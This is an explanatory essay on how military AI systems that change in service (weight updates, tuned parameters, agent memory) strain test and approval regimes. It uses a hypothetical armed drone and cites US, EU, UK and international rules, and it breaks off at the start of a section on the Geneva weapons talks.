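# What counts as a military system learning during operations

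## What can change inside a trained system, and what stays fixed

Some military systems keep changing after they enter service. A drone's software may adjust itself to ice on the wings, or a planning assistant may carry notes from one day's work into the next. Both are loosely called learning during operations. The term applies to weapons and to the decision-support software that staffs use to sort intelligence and plan missions. Testers examine such a system before it enters service, and government lawyers may also examine it if it is a weapon. Everyone who later relies on their work assumes that the system in the field is still the one they examined.

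Whether a particular change deserves the word "learning" depends on whose definition one uses. The mechanics underneath are the same either way.

### Training, weights and inference

Engineers train an image classifier to tell a truck from a tank instead of writing the rules by hand. They start with a program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. They run labelled pictures through it and adjust the weights until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Strictly speaking, weights are a subset of a model's parameters, which also include biases and other trainable values, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). In everyday use, "the weights" means the whole set.

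The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. The training software measures how wrong the program is on a batch of examples, works out how that error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a weight is 0.800, the slope is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.795. One step has very little effect, but training repeats it for every weight on many batches of examples. A finished weight usually has no meaning that a tester could look up, because its effect depends on all the other weights.

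Running the finished model on new data is called inference, and it does not change the model's weights. A classifier that has processed ten thousand frames of video has the same weights as it did before the first frame. A model's behaviour improves with use only if somebody has built a system around it for that purpose. A model is frozen if its weights do not change after testing until a declared new version replaces it.

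### A drone with three components

In this hypothetical example, a flight controller keeps an armed reconnaissance drone stable and on course. An image classifier searches the camera feed and proposes targets to a human operator. A language-model agent at the ground station drafts the mission plan, which a commander approves or rejects.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels: the model, which interprets and reasons; the agent, which is the model plus its memory, its tools and the software loop that runs it; and the deployed system, which adds other agents, the operators and their organisation. The planner in the example is plausible. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, launched a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting support.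 According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The department says they do not select or strike targets autonomously.

The three components of the drone hold different things that could change:

| Component | Weights | Tuned parameters | Context and memory |
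| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight controller | None: engineers wrote its equations by hand | Control gains | None |
| Image classifier | Yes | Detection threshold | None |
| Planning agent | Yes, in its language model | None in this example | Orders, reports, notes from earlier missions |

### The formula

One line covers all three components:

output = f(input; weights, tuned parameters, context and memory)

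The letter f stands for the program, meaning its code and the layout of the model. An engineer who rewrites the code changes f, but that is an ordinary software change and doesn't require a theory of learning. The input is whatever has just arrived, such as a video frame, a gyroscope reading or a new order. The part after the semicolon is what the system already holds when the input arrives.

Unlike weights, tuned parameters are few, and the designers know what each one does. A control gain, for instance, sets how strongly the flight controller reacts to an error. With a roll gain of 2, a roll error of 3 degrees produces 6 degrees of aileron. Similarly, the detection threshold sets the score an object must exceed before the classifier proposes it as a target. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.70. A half-hidden vehicle scores 0.64, so the operator doesn't see a proposed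 target. If the on-board software then lowers the threshold to 0.60 because haze has been reducing all the scores, the same frame run through the same weights produces a proposed target on the operator's screen.

Context is the text and data that a language model receives for its current task. Persistent memory is what an agent stores and reuses in later sessions. The agent's software can save notes at the end of one session, then retrieve those that look relevant at the start of a later one and add them to the context. For example, suppose a planning agent saves "small-arms fire in the northern valley" on Monday. When it receives the same order again on Thursday, it retrieves the note and drafts a route through the south, even though its weights have not changed.

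The placement of the semicolon is awkward because the language model receives the saved note and the new order in the same way, as text to process, so one could call both input. The formula puts the note to the right of the semicolon because the agent already had it when the order arrived. This is consistent with *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which treats the databases from which software fetches extra text for a model as components of the AI system. Under its definitions, these databases are not parts of the AI model because they contain no trained parameters, so a promise to freeze "the model" does not cover them.

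Freezing the weights fixes one of the three things after the semicolon, but the other two can still change. Some designers rely on this. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a design whose trained parts, for sensing, reasoning and action, are all frozen when it leaves the laboratory. Each new competence it acquires in the field is stored in a separate memory all at once, with no gradient step. The memory never acts on the world directly. Such a machine would be frozen in the strict sense, but its purpose would be to gain new abilities after delivery.

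A system can build on experience during use by improving its context or by changing its weights, and work in scientific computing illustrates both. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to seek record-breaking solutions to single hard problems, such as making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. Earlier systems kept the model frozen, stored its past attempts in a buffer and used them to write better prompts, so only the context improved. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the buffer but also trained the model on its own attempts, with 50 rounds of weight changes and 512 attempts per round. On one type of chip, their best code ran in 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry. They used a computing service rather than hardware that would fit on a drone, and they wanted one good answer rather than a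 model to keep. An inspector who compared the weight files before and after use would detect the weight changes but not the improved prompts.

### Four kinds of change

An online weight update is a change a system makes to its own weights while in use. When the drone's operator rejects a proposed target, the on-board software uses the rejection as a new training example and slightly adjusts the classifier's weights before its next pass.

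On-board parameter adaptation automatically retunes a few quantities that the designers chose in advance, without changing the weights. For example, if a near miss tears away part of an aileron, the flight controller might raise its roll gain from 2.0 to 2.6 so that the drone responds as it did before.

The planning agent changes differently, through in-context adaptation, in which new text alters what the language model does. When the agent receives a report of an air-defence radar, it plans the next leg around the radar. If the report is also saved to persistent memory, the agent can include the same detour in plans it drafts weeks later.

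When a drone's classifier is retrained between missions, people control the change. Engineers collect the drone's footage, train a new version of the classifier on it, check the result and install it before the next flight.

Online weight updates and retraining between missions both change the weights, so the formula alone does not distinguish them. They differ in who makes the change and whether anyone looks at the new version before it is used. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, treat periodic retraining and online learning together as ways a system can change after deployment. For both, they ask for monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful configuration control, meaning a record of which versions of hardware, software and data make up an approved system.

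The kinds of change also interfere with one another. Suppose the engineers install a retrained classifier that gives every object a higher score, while the drone keeps the threshold of 0.60 that it set in the haze. Each choice was reasonable at the time, but together they could show the operator many false targets.

### When the surroundings change instead

A system can also start to fail when nothing inside it has changed. If snow falls, or the enemy starts covering its vehicles with a new kind of netting, the classifier misses half of what it used to find because its input has changed. Kapusta and colleagues call this drift, and they use the same word for wear in the equipment, such as a degrading sensor or a failing actuator. They describe algorithms designed to learn over time as having, in effect, "internal drift". The sensor is a borderline case because it is part of the drone, but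 a scratched lens affects the classifier as a change in the weather does, by altering its input.

The two kinds of change can look identical to the operator, because the drone misses vehicles either way. One way to tell them apart is to run the frames that testers used through the classifier again. If the outputs are the same as before, the classifier's weights and threshold are probably unchanged and the problem lies outside it. If the outputs differ, something in the classifier or its software has changed. This check is weaker for the planning agent, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Engineers would have to compare many new runs with many earlier ones.

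An adaptive system blurs the separation further, because changes outside it cause changes inside it. If a drone's classifier has fixed parameters and a fixed threshold, snow makes classification harder but changes nothing inside the system. If the threshold is adaptive, snow changes it, and that change may persist after the snow melts.

Official approval can depend on both a system's algorithms and the conditions of its use. DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires a senior review of certain systems. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes a passage from the directive that calls for a new review when a variant's algorithms differ substantially from what officials approved. The passage also calls for one when the variant's intended missions, operational environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ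 substantially and the difference takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

### Missions and operations

The phrase "during operations" leaves the time scale unclear. DoD (2021), a dictionary of military terms, defines a sortie as an operational flight by one aircraft. A mission, in the sense that fits a drone, is the dispatch of one or more aircraft for one particular task. An operation is "a sequence of tactical actions with a common purpose or unifying theme". The dictionary also gives "operation" a second sense that includes carrying out a single mission, so the two terms overlap. It helps to separate them more strictly, using "mission" for one sortie or task and "operation" for the campaign of many missions to which it belongs.

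Suppose the drone flies forty missions in a six-week operation, and engineers install a retrained classifier once a week. No weights change during a mission, but by the last week the drone is flying with a classifier that did not exist when the operation began. If retraining counts as learning, the drone learns during the operation even though it does not learn during any mission.

Real designs restrict when a system can change. *Train the Trainers* (2026) proposes an AI assistant for soldiers who give their comrades mental-health support on the battlefield. The assistant's language models undergo further training only "between operational cycles", which the paper presents as a way to keep the system stable and safe during live conversations. This restriction does not limit how much the assistant may change over several cycles.

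### What the approval covers

An operational test measures how well one configuration of a system, called the test article, does its job under realistic conditions. The fielding authority relies on that result when it approves the system for service. A weapons review is a state's assessment of whether it could lawfully use a new or modified weapon.

Both need a system that stays fixed long enough to examine. In its manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024) has testers use one set of data to probe the trained model "when intended learning is complete". That condition fits the drone's classifier if it is frozen, but is harder to apply if the classifier trains itself in flight. The manual as issued in December 2024 does not cover the planner, because it excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature. The planner also has no obvious point at which its learning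 is complete, because it accumulates notes for as long as anyone uses it. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that retains information is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change.

Neither the view that any internal change makes a different system nor the view that only a new version number does can be right for every component of the drone. Under the first, the drone would lose its approval the first time a gust of wind made the flight controller adjust a gain, and no adaptive system could stay approved. Under the second, the planner could fill up with months of unchecked notes and the drone would still count as the system that passed. It remains to determine which of these changes make the approved system a different one.

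## The frozen-model assumption in military testing

Nobody can test a weapon or a planning tool in every situation it will meet. Testers try one copy of the system in a limited number of situations, and commanders then rely on other copies, months later and somewhere else. They have to infer from the trials how those copies will perform, and that inference can be wrong even when the testers made no mistakes.

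Richard and colleagues describe this inference as an assurance case, made up of claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what must hold for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what testers have observed. The argument explains why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service. Richard and colleagues are mainly concerned about programmes where the claims and evidence are in order but nobody has examined the argument. Such a programme has met every procedural requirement, but its test results may not support the decision to field the system.

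For the image classifier on the hypothetical drone, the inference runs as follows:

1. The programme states a claim, for example that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 vehicles under the conditions of the planned operation.
2. Testers choose a sample of those conditions (times of day, terrain, weather, types of vehicle) and decide what counts as a failure.
3. They run the test article on the sample and count the failures.
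4. They use statistics to turn the count into an upper limit on the test article's failure rate under conditions like those they sampled.
5. They argue that the limit also applies to the fielded drones, because those drones behave as the test article did and will meet similar conditions.

The first four steps end when testing ends, but the argument in the last step has to stay true for as long as the drones are in service. That argument includes the frozen-model assumption that evidence gathered on the tested system still describes the fielded one until someone declares a change.

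### What 300 clean trials show

Passing 300 independent trials without a failure does not show that a classifier never fails, because one that fails once in a thousand trials would pass the same test about three times in four.

To see what the result does rule out, suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The classifier then succeeds in each trial with probability 0.99, and the probability that it succeeds in all 300 is

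0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A classifier that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass the test only about one time in twenty, and a worse one even less often. Testers report this as a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. When no trial fails, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that no trial influenced another and that the same system was used in all 300 trials. It also assumes that the testers drew the test conditions at random from those the system would face in the operation.

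### If the system changes

Now suppose the classifier changes after the test. The engineers have kept a copy of the tested version, so they run both versions on the same inputs from the field and find that the outputs differ on 2% of them. Take any input on which the new version fails. Either the tested version gives the same output, in which case it fails too, or the two versions disagree. It follows that

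failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of tested version + rate of disagreement

If the tested version's error rate is at most 1% and the changed version disagrees with it on 2% of inputs, the changed version's error rate is at most 3%. That figure assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement is a new mistake. The change might equally have been an improvement, but the comparison can't show that, because nobody has checked which version was right. Engineers can make the comparison without knowing the right answers, so they can use footage from the operation itself, which is usually unlabeled.

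In practice, the engineers would also have to estimate the disagreement rate. If they compare the versions on 300 randomly chosen inputs and find no difference, the 95% upper bound on disagreement is again about 1%. The combined bound is then about 2%, but it holds with only 90% confidence, since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

If nobody knows how often the versions disagree, the rate could be anything up to 100%, so there is no useful bound. A commander would be in this position if the drone had been adjusting its own weights and nobody had saved the tested version or logged the changes. The 300 trials would still be an accurate record of the tested classifier, but that classifier would no longer exist.

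Running another 300 trials on the new version solves the problem if that version then stays the same. But if a system updates itself after every trial, each version is tested only once. At 95% confidence, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. To conclude more, testers need a reason to believe that the updates are small. They also need to account for the combined effect of the updates, because fifty updates that each change 0.2% of the outputs could together change as many as 10%.

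### Why freezing is not enough

If the classifier is frozen, the disagreement term is zero, but the bound still describes only the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose they ran 290 of the 300 trials in clear weather and 10 in snow, and the operation then moves into the mountains in winter. Only 10 trials bear directly on the new conditions, even though the weights have not changed. Since 0.74 to the power 10 is about 0.05, the bound on the failure rate in snow is 26%. Without any snow trials, there would be no bound for snow unless someone could argue that snow makes little difference.

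Engineers can often make such an argument for older kinds of equipment. They test an aircraft at several speeds and estimate how it will behave at the speeds in between, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly and they can use physics to predict where it will not, as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why this fails for many trained models. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and engineers usually have no theory that predicts where these jumps will occur. Test plans that rely on estimates between tested points therefore tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is.

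Testers also cannot test every combination of conditions directly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors a test might vary, including sun angle, visibility, vegetation, surface hardness, bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions. It estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

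A further problem is that an enemy does not choose conditions at random. Suppose one type of netting always defeats the classifier but covers only one vehicle in a thousand when the testers collect their sample. The netting adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, and 300 trials will probably not include it. Once the enemy notices that the netting works and puts it on every vehicle, the failure rate rises to nearly 100%.

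Commanders can also change the conditions by giving a system a new job. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out new techniques for using the same bomb. An autonomous system has no crew in continuous control to make such adjustments, so its testers will probably have to show whether it can handle the new task. One of the guidebook's examples is a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was built for a low-intensity conflict, but is then needed in a war where GPS is unavailable. Another is a ground vehicle designed for marked American roads that has to drive on the left in Britain.

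A frozen system therefore needs monitoring too. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the usual method is to compare the statistics of recent inputs with those of the data used to train and test the model. Designers may have to add recording equipment to do this, even though no single mission requires it.

Such a comparison should detect snow, since snowy images differ measurably from clear ones, but it can miss a change in what the images mean. If the enemy starts moving missiles in ordinary civilian lorries, the footage looks the same as before and the classifier keeps labelling the lorries as harmless. When the monitor raises an alarm, it shows only that the inputs are unfamiliar, not how many more mistakes the classifier is making.

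Freezing a model can also put a force at a disadvantage. The guidebook on autonomous systems notes that a system able to learn in the field, if it were trustworthy, could have a significant advantage over a static one whose responses an enemy can predict. Freezing makes it easier to keep test evidence valid, but it may leave the force with a system that keeps making the same mistake until engineers send a replacement.

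### Eight assumptions behind the test methods

The 300-trial example makes its assumptions explicit. Real test procedures often leave them unstated, and Richard and colleagues tried to recover them. They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly from defence ministries, test agencies and advisory bodies, and extracted 240 practices. To count, a practice had to be described clearly enough for a reader to identify what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. The researchers then worked out what each method presupposes about its test article. They kept an assumption only if a description stated it or directly implied it, and eight remained:

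| Group | What the methods assume |
| --- | --- |
| Specifiability | Testers can divide the relevant behaviour into classes and sample from each |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs when they design the test |
| Specifiability | The tools, platforms and services connected to the system are known before deployment |
| Stability | Repeated trials under the same conditions are independent draws from a stable process |
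| Stability | Evidence stays valid until a declared change triggers new validation |
| Stability | The system's objective stays fixed from test design through execution |
| Composability | The way a component behaves in tests is a reliable guide to how it behaves once installed |
| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system well enough, and has the authority and time, to prevent unacceptable behaviour |

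Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions. The two that matter most for a system that changes in service are those about repeated trials, which they call repeatability, and declared changes, which they call evidence currency.

A test can be repeatable even if its results vary. The result of a die throw varies, but we can test whether the die is fair because the odds stay constant and one throw does not affect the next. Similarly, a language model that words its answer differently each time can still be tested if the odds of a bad answer stay constant. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which repeated runs varied substantially even under settings that users expect to produce identical output.

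Agents are harder to test because they work in many steps and each step affects the next. A planning agent that happens to consult the weather service before the intelligence reports may rule out a route early and never return to it. Two staffs could give the agent the same problem and receive different plans without either having made an error. An evaluator needs to know how widely the agent's plans vary, and assessing either plan alone would not show this.

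Memory can also make trials depend on each other. Suppose testers run ten trials a day on the planning agent, which keeps notes during the day and starts each morning without them. If a bad note made early in the morning spoils everything that follows, the day's ten trials succeed or fail together. After 30 days without a failure, the testers have 300 successes, but only 30 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 10%, not the 1% that a tester who overlooked the notes would report.

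Richard and colleagues suggest running the same task many times with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory held constant, and recording how much the runs differ. Later behaviour outside this spread would be a sign of real change. However, the spread may depend on what the agent has in memory, so a baseline measured with an empty memory may be a poor guide to how much an agent's behaviour normally varies after a month of work.

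Evidence currency is another name for the frozen-model assumption. In practice, it depends on someone making and declaring a change to the system, the configuration record then showing a new version, and that version triggering new tests. Organisations support this process by freezing the deployed model, controlling versions and revalidating after specified changes.

Richard and colleagues found that established regression practice starts from declared software releases and provides no method for setting a new baseline when behaviour has changed inside an unmodified configuration. They list prompt templates, tools, operating policies and memory among the things that can alter an agent's behaviour while its underlying model stays the same. An organisation could add prompt templates to its configuration record without much trouble, because someone has to edit them. Memory is more difficult,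 because it changes during normal work and no engineer decides on each change. In one of their scenarios, an agent passes its own inferences from one naval watch to the next while the record continues to show an unchanged system.

One could try to close the gap by treating memory as part of the configuration. Every saved note would then be a declared change, and the agent might need revalidation several times a day. Freezing the memory would avoid this, but the agent would lose the continuity for which the military wanted it. Richard and colleagues prefer to let evidence expire. The approval would name the conditions under which test results lapse and the person responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and officials would repeatedly decide whether to field the system. They also think testers should defend narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one limited role, because the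 documented methods cannot support a broad claim about the whole system.

Evidence currency has another weakness that applies to frozen systems. It requires new testing when a configuration change is declared, but a change in the weather or the enemy's camouflage doesn't change the system's configuration. If officials relied on that trigger alone, the drone's test results would still count as valid when it operated in snow.

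The study has clear limits. It covers public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, so it reveals little about testing in China or Russia. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the problems. Some working habits of test teams may also fill the gaps already, but these are harder to find in public than formal frameworks. The researchers interviewed a dozen experts, chosen through personal relationships.

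More importantly, the study mostly inferred the strain on test methods by comparing the methods with the properties of agents. It did not put an agent through a standard military test and then measure how far its behaviour in service departed from the result. The study is therefore better evidence that the methods rest on these assumptions than of how badly the methods fail. It also leaves out classical machine learning, so its conclusions apply to the drone's planning agent but do not automatically extend to the image classifier.

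### What US testers have to do when a system changes

American guidance already recognises much of the problem. Of the three relevant documents, the DoD manual on operational testing, DoDM 5000.101, has the most authority because it imposes duties, while the two guidebooks offer advice. As issued in December 2024, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples, as the drone's classifier was. It excludes generative AI, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

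Within that scope, DoD expects systems to change. Test plans must state when, how and how often engineers train the models, and whether any training happens during the test. They must also identify which aspects of performance are changing and how those changes relate to earlier testing. As a system "learns and changes its behavior based on the input data it operates within", testers must characterise any unexpected behaviour. After fielding, testers must support monitoring, timely detection of data drift, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

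The program manager must write down the criteria that will trigger further testing once the system is in service, and the overall test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in either the design or the environment. This trigger is broader than a declared change of configuration and would cover the drone in the snow. The protection it gives depends on the criteria. The manual does not set a figure for how much change is too much, and the manager who sets the criteria is also responsible for the program's cost and schedule.

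DoD also requires the independent test data, which developers never see, to become more comprehensive over time. This is sensible because the enemy's equipment changes too, but it makes results from different years harder to compare. If a classifier scores 96% one year and 93% the next, the classifier may be worse or the test may be harder. Testers can tell which only if they keep the old test data and run the classifier on them again.

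The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers developmental testing, which is done while a system is being designed and built. The guidebook concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past" because plans for using machine learning call for continuous retraining and further learning. An evaluation therefore has to support conclusions about versions of the model that nobody has tested yet.

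The guidebook recommends that repeat tests of a learning system examine its worst performance as well as its average. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 1,000 images wrong before an update, with the errors scattered over many kinds of object. After the update it again gets 10 wrong, but all 10 are ambulances labelled as military trucks. The classifier is now far more dangerous, even though its average performance hasn't changed. The guidebook also advises programmes to set performance thresholds that trigger intervention and to keep the test teams and equipment that they would otherwise cut back after fielding.

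It is less useful on the people who work with a changing machine. Its discussion of human-machine teams contrasts human flexibility with machine reasoning that is generally fixed, and it excludes machines that actively learn. An operator who learned in training that the drone often misses vehicles under trees might keep compensating for that weakness after an update removed it, and would have no warning of a new weakness.

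The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, issued seven months later, uses the term "dynamic learning" for learning in the field. It describes systems that can modify their own algorithms while deployed, and says they are not yet widespread. Test results for such a system show only how it behaved at the time of the test. In the guidebook's example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, and it might be useful in that forest, but testers would need to find out what the vehicle now does when it meets a brown dirt road. They have to judge how well the system adapts as well as how well it performs during the test.

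One method the guidebook suggests for this is testing after acceptance, using field logs, realistic scenarios and teams that try to make the system fail. Such testing takes money and staff for as long as the system is in service, and it can disrupt operations. The guidebook also warns that outdated or overly burdensome testing could delay useful learning systems.

Both guidebooks also recommend runtime assurance, which makes the argument depend less on the part that changes. A monitor checks whether the trained model is dependable in the current situation and, if it is not, hands control to a simpler and more reliable alternative. Engineers could freeze the monitor and the alternative even if the model keeps learning, so the evidence about those two parts would stay valid for longer. But testers have to show that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the switch works and that the alternative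 can do the job. Changes outside the system can also affect the monitor, since a check designed around familiar inputs may not detect a new deception.

These documents give the least guidance on the planning agent at the drone's ground station. The manual does not cover the agent, and the guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that testing of generative AI is in its infancy and leaves emerging issues to future releases. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not act physically. A test team could borrow ideas from all three, but none sets out a procedure for an agent whose behaviour changes as its notes accumulate.

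## How standards, military rules and states define learning in use

The testing documents call for extra work when a system "learns" or "changes". The drone's planning agent might save a note, or its flight controller might raise a gain, and whether either counts as learning depends on the definition used. Some official definitions depend on which part of the system changed, and others on the effect of the change. Several important military texts contain no definition.

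### Improvement and memory

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the best-known definition in the textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). A program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. Applying this to the planning agent requires choosing a task and a measure, such as drafting routes and the share of drafts that the commander approves. If the agent's saved notes raise that share from 70% to 80%, the agent has learned by this definition, even though its weights stayed the same.

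Mitchell's definition covers only improvement because it describes what a research field tries to build. If a misleading note lowers approvals to 60%, the agent has not learned under this definition, although this is the change that should worry a tester most. A rule for deciding when an approval lapses also has to cover changes for the worse.

Control engineers care more about memory. In *Learning Control Systems* (1993), Jay Farrell and Walter Baker argued that a controller can adapt but not learn if it treats every situation as new. To learn, it has to link past experience to the situation it came from and recall that experience when the situation returns.

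Suppose ice forms on the drone's wings and the flight controller raises its roll gain from 2.0 to 2.3. When the ice melts, the gain returns to 2.0. The controller has learned, rather than just adapted, if it stored 2.3 together with the signs of icing and goes straight to that value the next time ice forms instead of searching for it again.

An engineer can check for memory by restoring the original conditions. If an adaptive detection threshold dropped from 0.70 to 0.60 in haze, it should return to 0.70 once the haze clears if the drone has no memory. If it stays at 0.60, the drone has retained an effect of the haze. But a change can also last because its cause does. A drone with a torn aileron will fly with a gain of 2.6 until someone repairs the aileron, which doesn't show that the controller has memory.

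### Civil definitions

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines continuous learning as ongoing, incremental training of an AI system during the operation phase of its life. It defines training as using training data to determine or improve the parameters of a machine-learning model, and it has a separate entry for retraining. An online weight update fits the definition of continuous learning, but saving a note to a text file does not, because the file is not a model parameter.

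It is harder to say whether adjusting the detection threshold counts as learning. The standard defines a parameter as an internal variable of a model that affects how the model computes its outputs. If the threshold is part of the classifier, a drone that keeps retuning it from incoming data is arguably training itself, but if it belongs to the software that reads the classifier's scores, the model hasn't changed. Engineers could draw the boundary either way without changing what the drone does.

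The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a looser term, adaptiveness. Under its 2023 definition, AI systems vary in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Its 2024 explanatory memorandum links adaptiveness mainly to machine learning and describes a system that modifies its behaviour through direct interaction with input and data. Its examples include a speech recogniser that adjusts to a person's voice and a personalised music recommender. A recommender could personalise its suggestions by retraining a model or by keeping a list of the songs someone skipped, so the planning agent's notes probably count as adaptiveness under this definition.

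The European Union's AI Act (2024) borrows the term "adaptiveness" from the OECD. Under the Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that does not change after deployment can still be an AI system. A recital explains that adaptiveness means "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". This excludes retraining by engineers, but it is unclear whether an agent that accumulates notes counts as "self-learning".

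Under the Act, when a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification. By analogy, if the drone's developer had declared that the threshold could move between 0.60 and 0.80, and testers had examined that range, a drop to 0.60 in haze would be part of the approved design. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so defence ministries could copy this rule but do not have to follow it.

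Aviation regulators make the clearest distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is static once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. A classifier retrained every week is therefore a series of learned systems, each needing its own approval. Regulators wrote this distinction for trained models, and it works badly for the planning agent because the agent's language model is fixed but the agent as a whole may behave differently every week.

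### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), regulates changes to a system but does not define learning. Its glossary has entries for "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but none for learning or adaptation. After initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded.

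Read literally, this covers changes a system makes to itself, whether or not anyone declares them. Each online weight update would be a further change. Nobody can test a system after an update that happens between two frames of video, so much depends on what counts as "appropriate", and the Pentagon's director of operational testing has a large say in that.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* was stricter on this point in its 2012 version, which required testers to run a regression test, a repeat of earlier tests, to confirm that a change had not damaged critical safety features. The 2023 version replaced this with testing by "best-available DoD means and methods". The new wording lets testers handle software whose outputs need not match the old ones exactly, but it also lets them do less testing.

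The directive leaves unclear whether a small parameter change creates a new operating state. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system" and requires additional testing for each new or revised state, as the director of operational testing decides. Suppose the drone's engineers list its states as searching, tracking and returning home. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 then creates no new state. If they include the threshold among the variables, the drone enters a new state whenever the haze thickens. The drone behaves identically in both cases, but only the second description leads to more tests.

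The directive is much clearer about retraining between missions, because it requires programmes to be ready for it. Testers must confirm that a system's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department therefore wants people to be able to replace a model quickly and then test the replacement, rather than treating a fixed model as the ideal.

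The directive requires a new senior review when a variant's algorithms differ substantially, but only for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The hypothetical drone only proposes targets, so it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, although the testing rules still apply. The directive also doesn't define "algorithm", so whether retraining the classifier each week changes its algorithm depends on whether the term includes the weights or only the program's code and layout.

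A revision of the directive may change this. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

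The planning agent falls outside the 2023 directive because it is not a weapon system. CSIS wants the revision to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. Its proposed definition includes any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude a planner that sends every draft to a commander. Elsewhere in the same analysis, however, CSIS extends the proposal to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might well include a route planner for an armed drone.

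### The Political Declaration and British policy

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration, which is not legally binding, says that states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI.

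The declaration defines neither term. "Continuously updating" could include an agent that adds to its notes every day, and the declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons, so the planning agent plausibly falls under it. Weekly retraining might also count, depending on how frequent updates must be to qualify as continuous.

The declaration's safeguard is weaker than its wording suggests. Monitoring can reveal a failure after it happens, whereas a test can find it beforehand. Critical safety features are also only part of what a tester examines. For example, the drone could start missing half the enemy's vehicles while its off switch and geographical limits still worked.

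Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is an internal directive that puts into practice the ethical principles the Ministry of Defence published in 2022. Under the principle on reliability, the ministry must regularly review and test a system's performance limits, "particularly as AI-enabled systems learn and evolve over time". The same principle covers systems that move into new contexts. This is practical because a drone needs to be checked again whether it has changed or has flown into snow. As a result, British officials rarely have to decide whether a change was learning, but they do have to decide how often to review and test systems.

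### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members normally act by consensus. Some governments have singled out learning as a danger in itself.

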